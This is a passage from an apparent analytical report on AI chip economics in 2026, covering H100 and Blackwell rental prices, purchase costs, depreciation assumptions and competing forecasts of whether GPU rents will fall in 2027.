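In a shortage, rent can rise far above what the chip costs its owner. An H100 bought for $30,000 costs about $60,000 once its share of servers and network is included. Spread over six years of continuous use, that is $1.14 an hour, before power, space and interest. This cost was the same in January and October, so most of the increase in rent was extra profit. A company that trained on its own chips didn't pay more in 2026, though it gave up more income by not renting them out.

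Purchase prices rose much less than rents. *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), by the GPU rental company Spheron, found single H100s listed at $25,000 to $35,000 in July, compared with Epoch AI's figure of $26,000 for 2025. New servers did become more expensive to make because of their memory.

Purchase prices can also change independently of manufacturing cost. IT之家 cites a report that a B300 system selling for about $600,000 on the international market sold for 18.5 million yuan in China in October, about 4.6 times as much. US export controls had made the system scarce in China, which raised its price there but not the cost of making it.

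### Useful life and amortised cost

The rise in rents has weakened the argument that AI chips lose their economic value within a few years. In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by assuming that their chips last too long. The assumed lifespan matters because the $60,000 machine costs $2.28 an hour if it is worthless after three years, twice what it costs if it lasts six. But SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 leases at the rate they had signed two or three years earlier, and Nvidia said that some multi-year renewals for that generation cost up to twice the original price.

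Ornn also publishes estimated prices for longer leases. Its five-year price for an A100 is 80% of the one-month price, although the design would be over eleven years old when the lease ended. For the H100 the five-year price is 60% of the one-month price, which implies that rents in the fourth and fifth years will average 47% of the current level, a fall of about 17% a year. The same calculation for the B200 gives a fall of 25% a year. These prices are analysts' estimates, not offers, and they include the usual discount for a long commitment. Ornn also earns money from the rental market. Still, the estimates show that even analysts who argue for longer chip lives expect rents to fall.

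Amortised cost is a poor guide in a year like 2026 because it falls to zero when chips stop losing value. If chips lose 28% of their value a year, the hardware cost of the 100,000-hour job on three-year-old H100s is about $84,000, but the owner could have rented the chips out for $274,000. Anyone deciding how to use chips during a shortage should count the lost rent. Studies that cover many years should still use a long-run rate of depreciation, because otherwise a temporary shortage would make training look free. But if the long-run rate for H100s is now 17% rather than 28%, the formula gives a hardware cost about 40% lower for the same starting value.

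### What to expect in 2027

Some evidence suggests the shortage is temporary. SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most of these contracts. It attributes the fall to new supply due in 2027, including over 600 megawatts from an Nvidia programme with smaller cloud companies and part of the 3 gigawatts SpaceX is building. SpaceX, which rents AI chips to other companies, cut its rates for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to Sen. It also offered H200s for early 2027 at around $5, about a quarter below Ornn's price at the time.

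On this view, better chips have kept lowering the cost of computing, and rents will fall too once enough of these chips are running. In purchase data, performance per dollar was flat from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled. If one-year H100 contracts fell back to the old trend line, with a dollar buying 30% more H100 time each year from October 2025 on, they would cost about $0.95 an hour at the end of 2027.

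The other view is that demand will continue to exceed supply. Scott (2026) reports in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* that Nebius, a specialist cloud provider, raised its H100 rate from $2.95 in May to $4.50 in October and said it could sell all its 2027 capacity immediately. Akash Network, which runs a GPU marketplace, suggests rents for newer chips could rise another 10% to 20% in 2027, while older chips get cheaper. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said rents were falling only for clusters of under 5,000 GPUs without fast connections, and were still rising steeply for large clusters.

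Musk has an interest in high rents, and his account fits poorly with SemiAnalysis' finding that customers can already reserve 20,000 GB300s from February 2027 and bargain over the price. But SpaceX was also looking to rent GB300s for its own use, and would take only chips that were already running. Futures prices would show what traders expect, but Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reported in November that regulators had not yet approved any contracts. The new supply makes lower rents in 2027 more likely than another year like 2026. A full return to the old trend by the end of 2027 is much less likely, since the price of one-year H100 contracts would have to fall about 60% from its April 2026 level.
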